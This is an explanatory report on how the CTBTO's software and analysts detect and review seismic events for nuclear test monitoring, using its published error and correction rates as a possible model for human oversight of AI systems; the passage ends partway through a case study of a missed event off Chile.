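# Automated detection and analyst review in nuclear test monitoring as a model for AI oversight

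## What is the nuclear test monitoring system, and why compare it with AI oversight?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, watches for violations with a worldwide network of instruments that record ground vibrations, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive particles and gas. Software first analyses the recordings and produces lists of events, most of which turn out to be earthquakes. Human analysts then review the last of these lists event by event. They remove events that never happened, correct the others, and search for events the software missed.

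The CTBTO has worked this way for more than two decades, and its staff and outside scientists have published extensively on how often the software errs and how many of those errors the analysts correct. Their findings may help anyone deciding how people should check the judgments of AI systems, which is a newer problem.

### The treaty and its status

Article I of the *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (CTBTO reprint, 2022) commits each state party not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The ban has no lower size limit, as the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) states explicitly. In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, writes that the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty all read the ban as covering any test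 that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, however small.

The treaty is not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in it have ratified, each of which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. Tonga's ratification in July 2026 brought the total to 179 out of 188 signatories, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026), but Tonga is not one of the 44, and nine of the 44 ratifications are still missing. The nine states, listed in the Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), are the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel, which have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have done neither; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023.

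The monitoring is therefore run provisionally by a Preparatory Commission in Vienna. Its provisional secretariat had 340 staff in mid-2025 and a budget of about $139 million for the year. The commission's work has become more contentious. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having already done so, which they deny.

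### The stations and the data centre

The CTBTO's International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. It uses four technologies. Primary seismic stations send data continuously, while auxiliary seismic stations send it when the centre in Vienna requests it. The table combines station counts from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) with the secretariat's figures for data availability, which is the share of expected data that certified stations delivered.

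| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Ground motion | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Ground motion | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the ocean | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at half the sites, noble gases | 80 | 73 | 96% (particles) |
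| Total | | 321 | 293 | |

A certified station has met the technical specification but may not work every day. The specification requires data availability above 98% for seismic and hydroacoustic stations, as Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues report in *CTBTO* (2012), a manual chapter written largely by the organisation's staff. The two seismic networks fell ten to fourteen percentage points short of that standard in 2024. The software and the analysts therefore often work without some of the data.

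The monitoring system relies mostly on its seismic stations. An explosion in the atmosphere would produce strong infrasound and large amounts of radioactive material, and one under water would be loud on the hydrophones, so a state that wanted to test in secret would most likely do it underground. Every nuclear explosion since 1980 has been underground. Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear, by detecting certain products of fission. But they can detect only what escapes into the air, and a well-sealed underground test may release very little.

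Coyne and colleagues write that during the negotiations, diplomats compared possible networks by how well each would detect a one-kiloton explosion, one with the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The figure was illustrative and never became a legal limit, so the ban covers explosions of any size, including those too small for the instruments to detect.

All the data go to the International Data Centre (IDC), the division of the CTBTO that employs the analysts. Its software turns recordings from the seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations into three successive event lists, the last about six hours after the data arrive. Analysts review the last list and issue the official bulletin. Another automatic step then sets aside events whose features show they are natural. Radionuclide samples are processed separately. The error figures most relevant to human oversight come from the processing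 of the station recordings, especially the seismic ones.

### Who decides whether a test took place

Under the protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the secretariat, which includes the International Data Centre (IDC), reports events and their measured features, and the states decide what the events were. Paragraph 18 of the protocol's first part reserves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the states. It also requires the IDC to apply both "automatic processing methods and interactive human analysis" to the raw data. Once the treaty is in force, human review will therefore be a legal duty that managers cannot drop to save money, although the paragraph does not specify how many events a person must look at or how closely.

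The IDC reports where and when an event happened, how large it was, and how well it fits the criteria for a natural source. The protocol calls for that fit to be expressed as a number rather than as a pass or fail. States can then use the material as they like, and they have access to all the raw data. They can have the IDC apply their own national criteria to its bulletins, or ask its experts for a special analysis of one event. They may also use satellites and other national sources that the CTBTO does not have.

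If the treaty were in force, a state that remained suspicious could demand an explanation, which the other state would have to give within 48 hours. It could also request an on-site inspection, which the CTBTO describes as the treaty's "ultimate verification measure". A team of up to 40 people could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, with a possible extension of up to 70 more.

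This gap affects the record of errors as well as diplomacy. Only inspectors could go to the site of a doubtful event and look. Without them, some of these events stay unresolved, and the analysts who worked on them may never learn whether they were right.

### Waves, magnitude and the trouble with small events

An earthquake or an underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. P-waves squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel and arrive first. S-waves shake it from side to side and arrive later. Both are body waves, which pass through the Earth's interior, while surface waves travel along its surface.

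Explosions and earthquakes produce these waves in different proportions. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, which produces strong P-waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which puts more of the energy into S-waves. The CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* compares two recordings from one station in South Korea. The recording of North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, shows large P-waves followed by much smaller S-waves, while that of a 2002 earthquake in the same region shows the reverse.

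Magnitude expresses the size of an event on a logarithmic scale, where each whole step means ground motion ten times as large. Seismologists calculate body-wave magnitude, mb, from waves that travel through the Earth, and surface-wave magnitude, Ms, from waves that travel along its surface. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same mb, the explosion will usually have the lower Ms. Converting magnitude into explosive yield is harder because the result depends on the local rock and how much water it holds.

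All of this works best for large events. The smaller the event, the fewer distant stations can detect its signals above the background noise. Surface waves, which are already weak for an explosion, may be undetectable, leaving no Ms to compare with the mb. Great depth would rule out an explosion, because nobody can drill that far, but the few stations that record a small event may not measure its depth precisely enough to help. Mines and quarries also set off chemical explosions all the time, and seismic waves alone cannot show whether an explosion was chemical or nuclear. Kimball accepts that it may be impossible to tell with any confidence whether a suspicious low-yield event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake. He includes in this group a disputed event in June 2020 near China's former test site at Lop Nur.

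### How to count the errors

A miss is a real event that the system fails to list. A false alarm is a listed event that is not real, usually a chance grouping of unrelated signals. Suppose that 60 real events occur in a day and the software lists 100 events, of which 50 are real. It has missed 10 events and raised 50 false alarms. Its recall, the share of real events that it found, is 50 out of 60, or 83%. Its precision, the share of its list that is real, is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Improving one tends to worsen the other, because a program that requires more evidence before it lists an event will raise fewer false alarms but miss more real events.

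The base rate is the share of cases that are the kind one is looking for, and for nuclear tests it is tiny. The IDC typically deals with more than 100 earthquakes a day, or over a million in thirty years. In roughly that period, according to the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, there have been fewer than 12 nuclear tests. That is less than one test for every 90,000 earthquakes.

A method that recognised every nuclear explosion and mistook only one earthquake in a hundred for an explosion would still flag about 11,000 earthquakes over the thirty years, along with the handful of tests. Its recall would be perfect, but its precision would be about 0.1%, with roughly a thousand false alarms for each real test. Almost any method for finding something so rare will produce mostly false alarms, which is a large part of why people have to review the output.

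The published error figures do not directly measure how well the system would catch the next nuclear test. They mostly concern whether a listed event happened at all, because nuclear tests are much rarer than other real events. A dozen cases are too few for a reliable recall figure, and the count would omit any secret test that nobody noticed. We therefore have to infer how well the system would detect a test, mostly from how well it handles earthquakes.

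### Why compare this with AI oversight?

Automated systems now make more consequential judgments than people can check one by one. AI systems write software, run commands on computers, and help decide whose application or payment deserves a closer look. No organisation could hire enough people to review all of this output, so reviewers can check only a sample or the cases that another program flags as suspicious. Whether that is good enough depends on things that are hard to know in advance, such as how much the sampling or flagging misses and what reviewers do when cases arrive faster than they can handle them.

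The CTBTO has faced the same questions with a similar arrangement. It also looks for something very rare in a large amount of harmless material, with software making the first pass and trained experts the second. A missed test could let a state develop a new weapon unobserved, and a false accusation can also do harm. Trump has already used unconfirmed American charges against China and Russia as grounds for his threat to resume testing.

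The case is useful mainly because the errors are on record. Article IV of the treaty requires the secretariat to "monitor, assess and report on the overall performance" of the stations and the data centre, and member states can check the results because they have the same data. The analysts in Vienna review every event on the final automatic list, which is more than most overseers of AI can hope to do. If human review has trouble even there, it is likely to have more trouble where people see only a fraction of the cases.

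Comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI are common, but they usually don't address how automated detection and analyst review work together. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on the nuclear field for lessons in governing AI. When such writing discusses test-ban monitoring, it tends to focus on how states could verify a future AI treaty. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) examines past agreements for undetected violations and finds no known major failure in the strongest widely used system of each main type. A proposal from Uppsala University (2026) borrows from the CTBTO's design for a "Global AI Monitoring Network", which would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing and could trigger inspections. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* discusses the 1963 test-ban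 talks, when seismology could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake and each government had to make a political decision about how much doubt to accept. These discussions of monitoring all concern whether a state or company is keeping its commitments.

The closest thing to a comparison between AI oversight and the analysts' daily work is a set of slides by Elena Tomuta, head of the IDC's software applications section. *Trustworthy AI Systems: Lessons Learned from an Arms Control Application* sets out the path from raw data to the analysts' corrections and describes the move from a rule-based program to machine learning in the step that builds events. Nobody seems to have compared the analysts' published corrections and workloads with the evidence on how people review AI systems. The comparison in this report is new in that sense, and critics have not yet examined it.

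## How does software turn ground vibrations into a list of events?

The IDC's software first searches each station's recording separately for signals that stand out from the background noise. Then it tries to work out which signals at different stations came from the same earthquake or explosion. This second stage uses only the measurements saved in the first, such as a signal's time and direction, and not the recordings themselves. A bad measurement at one station can therefore spoil the record of an event that other stations recorded well.

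### Picking a signal out of the noise

The ground at a seismic station never stops moving, because wind, ocean waves and traffic all shake it. The detector looks for a sudden increase in the movement. It divides the average size of the movement over a short recent period (the short-term average, or STA) by the average over a longer one (the long-term average, or LTA):

ratio = STA / LTA

Coyne and colleagues report that the short period is typically one second and the long one 60 seconds. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the software records a detection, which seismologists also call an arrival. Typical thresholds are about 3.5 to 6, depending on the station and frequency band.

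Suppose the ground has moved by 2 nanometres on average over the past minute and by 9 over the past second. The ratio is 4.5, which exceeds a threshold of 3.5. On a stormy day, the background might be 4 nanometres, and the same signal might raise the one-second average to about 10. The ratio would then be 2.5, and the detector would miss the signal.

Filtering out unhelpful frequencies and combining many sensors both make signals easier to detect. Thirty of the 50 primary seismic stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over an area that is usually a few kilometres across but can exceed 60. The software shifts the sensors' recordings in time so that a wave from one chosen direction lines up, then adds them together. The wave grows in the sum, while the noise, which differs from sensor to sensor, partly cancels out. The sum is called a beam, and the software makes many beams for each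 array, using different directions, speeds and frequency bands. Coyne and colleagues give an example from the GERES array in Germany, in which one signal reached a ratio of 7.5 on the best beam, above the threshold of 3.5, but only 3.0 on another beam, whose threshold was 4.0.

The software keeps the beam with the highest ratio and adjusts the arrival time by up to two seconds, to the point where the signal seems to begin. It estimates the uncertainty of an automatic arrival time at roughly 0.7 to 1.7 seconds. After an analyst has reviewed the time, the range is 0.1 to 1.1 seconds.

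The network produces many thousands of detections a day, and as many as 90% of them are false, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth), which introduced a newer program for combining detections into events. A higher threshold would remove some of the false detections, but also some of the weak signals that matter most for detecting a small test.

### Measuring direction and labelling the wave

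A wave from the north reaches an array's northern sensors first. The software tries many combinations of direction and speed and calculates the delays each would produce between the sensors. It shifts the recordings to remove those delays, adds them together, and keeps the combination that gives the strongest total signal. Seismologists usually express the speed as its inverse, slowness. If two sensors lie 3 kilometres apart along the wave's path and record it 0.25 seconds apart, the slowness is 0.083 seconds per kilometre and the speed is 12 kilometres per second.

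A wave's apparent speed is the speed at which it seems to sweep across the array. A wave from a distant source comes up steeply from below and reaches all the sensors at nearly the same moment, so it appears very fast. Slowness, the inverse of apparent speed, is therefore a rough guide to both distance and wave type, and the software uses it to label arrivals at arrays. Under the typical settings, an arrival with an apparent speed of at least 11 kilometres per second counts as a P-wave from more than about 2,200 kilometres away. Between 5.7 and 11, it counts as a P-wave from a nearer source, and between 2.9 and 5.7, as an S-wave from a nearer source. The software treats anything slower as noise.

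The other primary seismic stations have no array. They record ground motion in three directions at a single point, and the software infers the wave's direction from that motion, which is less precise than using an array. At these stations, either fixed rules or small neural networks choose the label, partly from how straight the motion is and how much of it is horizontal.

### Combining arrivals into events

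A program called Global Association (GA), written in the 1990s, combines the arrivals. Suppose an earthquake happens at noon, 3,000 kilometres from the nearest primary station. Its P-wave reaches the station about five minutes and 45 seconds later. GA has only the arrival, so it has to test every place the wave could have come from.

*Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (Bobrov, Kitov and Zerbo, 2011) describes how GA searches for events. A grid of cells covers the Earth's surface and extends downwards where deep earthquakes are known to occur. For each cell, GA checks whether each arrival at the nearest station could have come from that cell. An arrival that fits becomes the "driver", the starting point for a possible event. In the example, the arrival at 12:05:45 fits the correct cell and implies that the earthquake happened at noon.

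GA then predicts when the waves should have reached other stations. At a station 6,000 kilometres from the earthquake, the P-wave should arrive at about 12:09:30. If that station recorded an arrival close enough to the predicted time, with about the right direction and slowness, GA adds the arrival to the event. The permitted error depends on the station and the cell.

One arrival can fit many cells, so the search produces far more candidate events than there were real ones, often including near-copies from neighbouring cells. This is deliberate. *Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS) Global Associator (GA)* (Heck, 2021), a set of slides on rewriting the version of GA used in the United States, describes GA's philosophy as building every possible hypothesis and gradually filtering down to the best ones. The rewritten program removes redundant candidates, locates those that remain, resolves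 conflicts between them and then checks whether each has enough evidence.

To locate an event, the IDC's software starts from a rough position and time and compares the predicted arrivals with the observed ones. It then moves the event to reduce the sum of the squared errors:

sum of ((observed − predicted) / uncertainty)²

The sum includes errors in time, direction and slowness. Dividing each error by its uncertainty gives less weight to measurements that are likely to be wrong. An arrival two seconds late adds 4 to the sum if its uncertainty is one second, but only 1 if its uncertainty is two seconds. The uncertainty covers both the measurement and the model of how fast waves travel through the Earth. The software repeats the adjustment at least four times and stops when an adjustment moves the event's estimated location by less than half a kilometre and its time by less than half a second.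 If the adjustments keep growing, the software abandons the calculation.

Two candidate events conflict when they contain the same arrival, because an arrival can belong to only one event. GA resolves these conflicts using rules with many adjustable settings that are slow and difficult to tune. A candidate that loses an arrival may no longer have enough evidence to stay on the list.

### How much evidence an event needs

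The IDC calls its minimum standard the event definition criteria. To enter the official Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), an event needs arrivals at three or more primary stations and a total weight of at least 4.6. Primary stations in this sense include the hydroacoustic and infrasound stations. The weight counts the measurements that went into the location, and Coyne and colleagues give the points for each:

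| Arrival | Time | Direction | Slowness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First P-wave at a seismic array | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Later wave at a seismic array | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| First P-wave at a three-component station | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Later wave at a three-component station | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hydroacoustic | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Infrasound | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

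P-waves at three arrays give 5.4 points, which is more than enough. One array and two three-component stations give exactly the 4.6 required. Three three-component stations give only 4.2, so the event also needs a later wave at one of them. P-waves and S-waves at two arrays give 6.6, but the event fails because it has only two stations. Auxiliary stations add no weight, but they improve the location.

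An arrival adds the same number of points to the weight whether its signal is strong or weak, and whether it fits the location closely or barely. The weight therefore measures the quantity of evidence much more than its quality.

The automatic lists have a lower threshold of 3.55, so P-waves at two arrays, which total 3.6, are just enough. Bobrov and colleagues note that even one station can be enough if it recorded several waves from a nearby source. The lower threshold lets in more false events, but it gives analysts a chance to find a third arrival that the detector missed. Analysts also save real events that still don't meet the REB's standard. These go into the Late Event Bulletin (LEB), which contains every event the analysts have reviewed and saved.

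### Why there are three lists

GA runs three times because some data take hours to arrive. The first Standard Event List, SEL1, comes out within an hour of the recordings and uses only data from the primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations. The software then requests recordings from auxiliary seismic stations within about 3,300 kilometres of each listed event, and from more distant ones likely to have detected it.

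SEL2 comes out within four hours and adds these recordings and the infrasound data. Sound takes nearly an hour to travel 1,000 kilometres through air, while a P-wave covers that distance in a little over two minutes. SEL3, the list that analysts review, comes out within six hours and adds any data that arrived late.

An event missing from SEL1 triggers no request of its own, so SEL2 may have little extra data for finding it. A false event in SEL1 triggers requests to stations for signals that don't exist.

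The CTBTO makes all three lists available to its member states. SEL1 can alert a government to a possible event near a known test site, so that its own seismologists can examine the recordings straight away. The reviewed bulletin takes much longer. The IDC's target was ten days when Coyne and colleagues wrote, and is to become 48 hours once the treaty is in force. An event in SEL1 that twenty stations detected is almost certainly real, even if its estimated location later changes. If only two stations detected it, the event is a reason to look at the recordings, but it would be reckless to base an accusation on it.

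### How the errors arise

Small events cause most of the trouble. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so GA works mainly with weak signals, whose times and directions are poorly measured. It has to allow for fairly large measurement errors to avoid missing many real events, but this also makes it easier for unrelated arrivals to fit together as one event.

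The number of possible combinations also grows much faster than the number of arrivals. With 10 arrivals at each of three stations, there are 1,000 ways to choose one from each. With 20 at each, there are 8,000. Most combinations fit no possible event, but some will fit one by accident.

LeBras (2000), in *Multi-Sensor Data Fusion Project Final Report*, demonstrated the effect of noise using 15 days of artificial hydroacoustic data containing ten real events. Without noise, the software found all ten and listed nothing else. When random arrivals were added at an average of two a day, it missed one event and listed 16 false ones. At eight a day, it missed three and listed 219 false ones, almost 14 times as many.

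These simulated stations could not measure direction. When LeBras added directions accurate to three degrees at the higher noise level, the false events disappeared and the software found all ten real ones. With an uncertainty of 12 degrees, it produced eight false events and missed one real one. The test was small and artificial, and today's seismic network is very different, but it shows that arrays are valuable because the directions they measure rule out most of the combinations that fit by time alone.

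A real event can also appear twice, as a "split event". A large earthquake produces many arrivals at each station, including reflections from layers inside the Earth. The detector may also trigger again as the shaking dies away. If GA's first location is slightly wrong, some of these arrivals will fall outside the permitted errors. GA can then combine them into a second event, perhaps in a nearby cell or a minute later.

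The opposite error is a "mixed event", which combines arrivals from two real events. This can easily happen after a large earthquake, when aftershocks come so quickly that their waves overlap. A station close to one aftershock may record it first, while a station on the other side of the world records the other first. If GA joins these two arrivals, it may place the event where neither aftershock happened. It may also leave one aftershock with too few arrivals to be listed.

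A wrong wave label can do similar damage. Suppose a station 1,000 kilometres from an earthquake records an S-wave, and a small error in slowness puts its apparent speed at 5.8 kilometres per second instead of 5.5, so the software labels it a P-wave. A P-wave from that earthquake should have arrived more than a minute and a half earlier, so the arrival no longer fits the earthquake. GA can change some labels under fixed rules, but if it doesn't correct this one, the earthquake loses a piece of evidence and may drop off the list. GA could also use the mislabelled arrival to build a false event.

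### What the silent stations could reveal

GA builds an event from the stations that detected something, but stations that detected nothing can be just as informative. If an event was supposedly strong enough for a distant, noisy station to record it, a low-noise station close to the event should have recorded it too. Older location methods do not use this evidence, as Arora and colleagues point out, so an event can stay on the list even when its pattern of detections makes no sense.

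NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, tested a remedy in *Application of detection probabilities in the IDC global phase association process* (2011). It used past events to estimate how likely each station was to detect an event of a given magnitude in a given region. For example, the ARCES array in northern Norway had a 50% chance of detecting a magnitude 3.81 event in one part of China. The probability rises with magnitude along the S-shaped curve of a cumulative normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the chance at magnitude 4.4 is about 98%.

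NORSAR then took events from SEL3, assumed that each was real, and estimated its magnitude from both the stations that had detected it and those that had not. From the magnitude, it calculated which stations should have recorded the event. One candidate in northwest Africa had arrivals at four stations, but three of them had almost no chance of detecting an event of that size there. An array in Niger, which had a 98% chance, recorded nothing. Of the four stations that supposedly detected the event, the third most likely to do so was still less likely than 22 other stations. The event was clearly false, and the analysts had left it out of both the REB and the LEB.

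A station may have detected nothing because it was out of order, so NORSAR also had to check whether each one was working at the time. In regions with few past events, it had to use average detection thresholds instead of regional ones. A missing detection is therefore less reliable evidence in places with few earthquakes, where an unexpected event would attract the most suspicion.

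## What do the analysts correct, and how often is the software wrong?

The analysts in Vienna reject around half of the events on SEL3, the automatic list, and add others that the software missed. According to Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, the analysts reviewed about 1,270,000 SEL3 events between June 1999 and May 2023. They saved 945,000 events in the LEB, of which 760,000 met the stricter standard of the REB. Many of the saved events were never on SEL3, so the ratio of saved events to SEL3 events, about three-quarters, does not measure how often the software was right.

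### Checking every listed event

The review starts with the "first pass", in which an analyst opens every SEL3 event in turn. Unlike GA, the analyst sees the recordings themselves and can judge whether the signals look like waves from a single source.

Analysts can change almost everything about an event. They can move an arrival time to when the wave actually begins, relabel the wave, remeasure its direction and slowness, remove a signal that belongs to another event, or add one that the software missed. The location program then recalculates the event's location and time. If more than six primary stations supply good arrival times, analysts leave the seismic directions and slownesses out of the calculation because these measurements are less precise and can skew the location.

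Analysts also add pP, a wave that travels up from the event, bounces off the surface and follows the P-wave to the station. The deeper the event, the longer the delay between the P-wave and pP. Graham and Le Bras, in *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, stress that pP is important because it helps to fix the depth, which can rule out an explosion.

From 2000 to 2020, analysts changed the times of 47% of the arrivals in the REB and the labels of 32%. They added 23% of the arrivals. So even when the software finds a real event, analysts often have to correct the details.

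Analysts also count it as evidence when a station recorded nothing, especially a good station near the supposed event. GA ignores such stations. *Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this evidence helps. The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict which SEL1 events the analysts had accepted, and set each model to keep 95% of the real ones. A model that used only basic facts, such as an event's depth, its magnitude and the number of stations involved, rejected 30% of the false events. Adding how well the arrival times and signal strengths fitted the event raised the figure to 35%. It rose to 59% when the researchers also added whether the stations that should have detected the event had done so, and whether there was a good explanation for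 those that had not.

Analysts spend at least half their working time looking for a third primary station and checking the huge number of alternative solutions for the smallest events, according to *International Data Centre* (2012), a study comparing the REB with a bulletin made by a different method.

At the end of the first pass, the analyst rejects the event or saves it in the LEB. An LEB event normally needs usable arrivals at three seismic stations in different places, two infrasound stations, or two hydroacoustic stations. Unlike the REB, the LEB does not require the seismic stations to be primary ones. Analysts may save an event with less evidence if they consider it "of particular interest", which leaves room for judgment about events that matter for the treaty.

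### Searching for events that are not on the list

The first pass deals mainly with events the software has listed. To find events it missed, analysts scan the data with several tools, which Ali and Alamneh describe in *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes*. One tool shows when waves from a possible event should have reached each station, so the analyst can look for signals at those times. Since 2018, analysts have also used a button that brings up likely events from NET-VISA, the newer association program.

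Analysts also search by eye. When they notice a strong, clear signal that no listed event explains, they can look for matching signals at other stations and build an event from them. This is especially useful after a large earthquake, when the waves of many aftershocks overlap. In 2020, analysts still did this only when they happened to come across such a signal, and nobody went through the remaining recordings systematically. By 2023, Qorbani and colleagues were listing manual scanning as a separate step.

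Finding the events that the software misses depends partly on other software. If every program misses an event, it will be found only if someone notices the signals.

### Second review and quality check

A lead analyst then reviews the results. *Lead Waveform Analyst*, a CTBTO vacancy notice on UNcareer, lists checking associate analysts' work and giving them feedback among the duties of the post. The lead analyst reviews each event's location, arrivals and other measurements, and can fill in what is missing. Because the lead analyst starts from events that a colleague has already built, the review is not an independent second analysis.

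Finally, analysts check the quality and consistency of the events in the LEB. The IDC's consistency guidelines cover such things as magnitudes and reflections from water. Events that meet the event definition criteria then go into the REB.

### How many of the listed events are false?

Between July 2018 and July 2019, 55.9% of SEL3 events had no counterpart in the REB, a share the IDC calls the inconsistency. The matching rule was fairly generous. Two events counted as the same if they shared at least two arrivals and were within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres) and 120 seconds of each other.

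The 55.9% without a counterpart are not all false alarms. Some are real events detected by too few primary stations for the REB, and *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (Kitov, 2026) points out that an event can fail the definition criteria and still be physically sound. Others may be leftovers from split events.

Graham and Le Bras report that over twenty years, about 50% of events on the automatic list (SEL3) were left out of the official bulletin (REB), but only about 43% were left out of the LEB. These rates suggest that out of every 100 automatic events, analysts rejected about 43 and kept about seven in the LEB that were real but too poorly recorded for the REB. The other 50 went into the REB, usually after some correction.

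SEL1, the earliest list, also has a high error rate. Cohen and colleagues compared 587,407 SEL1 events from October 2013 to November 2023 with the LEB and found a valid match for only 41.63%. Because the comparison was with the LEB, the remaining 58% cannot include events that analysts had saved in the LEB but left out of the REB. But the matching rule was stricter than the one for SEL3. An event had to lie within 5 degrees (about 560 kilometres) and 60 seconds of its match and share arrivals from at least two stations. A real earthquake that SEL1 placed 700 kilometres from its true position therefore counted as invalid.

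One would expect SEL1 to be worse than SEL3 because it uses less data. But the difference between 58% and 43% doesn't measure the improvement, because the two studies cover different periods and probably matched events in different ways.

### How many real events does the list lack?

In the same thirteen months of 2018 and 2019, SEL3 contained 69.75% of the events in the REB, a share the IDC calls the overlap. The software missed the other roughly 30%.

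Together with the false-alarm rate, this shows how much work the analysts face. Suppose that the REB for some period contains 100 events. SEL3 contains about 70 of them. Since only 44.1% of SEL3 events have a counterpart in the REB, the whole list must be about 158 events long:

69.75 / 0.441 ≈ 158

About 88 of these 158 events have no REB counterpart. If we treat the REB as the truth, the software's recall is 70% and its precision is 44%. The analysts have to deal with those 88 events, correct the other 70, and produce another 30 that the software did not list in recognisable form.

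In the largest study of these additions, *Analysis and Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), Wang, Bittner and colleagues found that analysts had added 167,966 events to the LEB between January 2010 and November 2022. That is about 36 a day, or 27% of the LEB. Comparing the two lists by another method gave a share of 36%, which would be about 47 events a day. For 2000 to 2020, Graham and Le Bras put additions at about 20% of the LEB and 17% of the REB. Ali and Alamneh estimate that scanning adds roughly 17 to 21% of events.

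| What counts as missed | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| REB events that share too little with any SEL3 event | July 2018 to July 2019 | 30% of the REB |
| LEB events with an identifier not found in SEL3 | 2010 to 2022 | 27% of the LEB |
| LEB events with no statistical match in SEL3 | 2010 to 2022 | 36% of the LEB |
| Events that analysts added | 2000 to 2020 | 20% of the LEB, 17% of the REB |
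| Events that analysts added by scanning | Study using data to 2024 | 17 to 21% |

### Why the miss rates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study decides that two events are the same. Every event in the IDC's database has an identification number, which it keeps when an analyst changes its time, place or arrivals. The 27% consists of events whose identification number appears in the LEB but not in SEL3. This method is simple, but it doesn't account for how much the analyst changed the event.

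SEL3 might list an event in the Indian Ocean made up of four unrelated signals, one of which came from a small earthquake in Iran. If the analyst removes the other three, adds the right arrivals and moves the event to Iran, the event keeps its old number. The identifier method then counts the earthquake as found by the software, although a comparison of times, places and arrivals would show that the software missed it. The opposite error can occur when an analyst deletes a poor automatic event and builds a new one from mostly the same signals. The identifier method then counts a miss, although SEL3 contained something close to the real event.

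Wang and colleagues obtained the 36% with a program that calculates the probability that two events are the same. This is higher than the 27% for the same period, so the first kind of case may well be more common. If so, the identifier method credits the software with some events that analysts largely rebuilt. This might also explain part of the gap between 17% and 30% for the REB, though those two figures come from different periods.

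The choice of bulletin also affects how often the software appears to be wrong. The LEB includes events with weaker evidence than the REB does, so it contains more of the small events that software tends to miss. The IDC brought infrasound into its routine bulletins in 2010 and gave analysts NET-VISA's suggestions in 2018. Both changes gave analysts more events to add, and an average that starts in 2000 includes ten years without either.

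*Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the abstract of the talk in which the 27% appeared, gives about 20%, also by identifier. The software seems to miss between a sixth and a third of the events that the analysts eventually save, depending on the bulletin and the definition.

The long-term totals are consistent with the lower end of that range. If half of the 1,270,000 SEL3 events reached the REB, and those 635,000 events made up 83% of the bulletin with analysts adding the other 17%, the REB would contain about 765,000 events. Qorbani and colleagues count 760,000. Analysts leave about half of the automatic events out of the REB, but because they also add events, the total falls by only about 40%. The CTBTO's statement that review reduces the number of events by about half could be misread as describing the total.

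### What kind of event does the software miss?

Most of the missed events are small. The magnitudes of the added events in Wang and colleagues' study centre on about 3.5. Half of these events had fewer than four contributing stations, and 90% had fewer than eight. Ali and Alamneh also find that the great majority of scanned events are below magnitude 4.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that most of the added events are infrasound events, which is hard to reconcile with other IDC figures. Qorbani and colleagues count only 53,500 LEB events with any infrasound arrivals up to May 2023. Even if analysts had added all of these events, they would make up less than a third of the 167,966 additions. Infrasound adds to the analysts' work, but the software must also miss many ordinary seismic events.

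Small earthquakes themselves matter little for monitoring the treaty, but the software could miss a small explosion in the same way. It also sometimes misses a larger event, as in a case that Wang and colleagues examined in detail.

### The event off Chile that the software lost

The event, which was missing from SEL3, had a magnitude of 4.4 and took place off the coast of central Chile, at 32.30 degrees south and 72.19 degrees west. It was larger than North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, which the IDC measured at 4.1. SEL3 did include that test, and all six North Korean tests are in the REB.

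Eight seismic stations, six of them primary, and one hydroacoustic station recorded the event. At the nearby seismic stations the signals began gradually and did not stand out much from the noise, while distant ones recorded them clearly. The detector picked up the arrivals, but the software assigned the correct wave label at only one of the eight seismic stations.

SEL1, the first automatic list, nevertheless included the event. GA had built it from four primary stations and given it a local magnitude of 3.8. Wang and colleagues checked whether this combination of stations made sense by looking at 4,845 past events within 2.6 degrees of the location. Three primary stations, in Bolivia, Argentina and Russia, each had a better than 60% chance of detecting such an event, and GA had used all three, so the combination was sensible.

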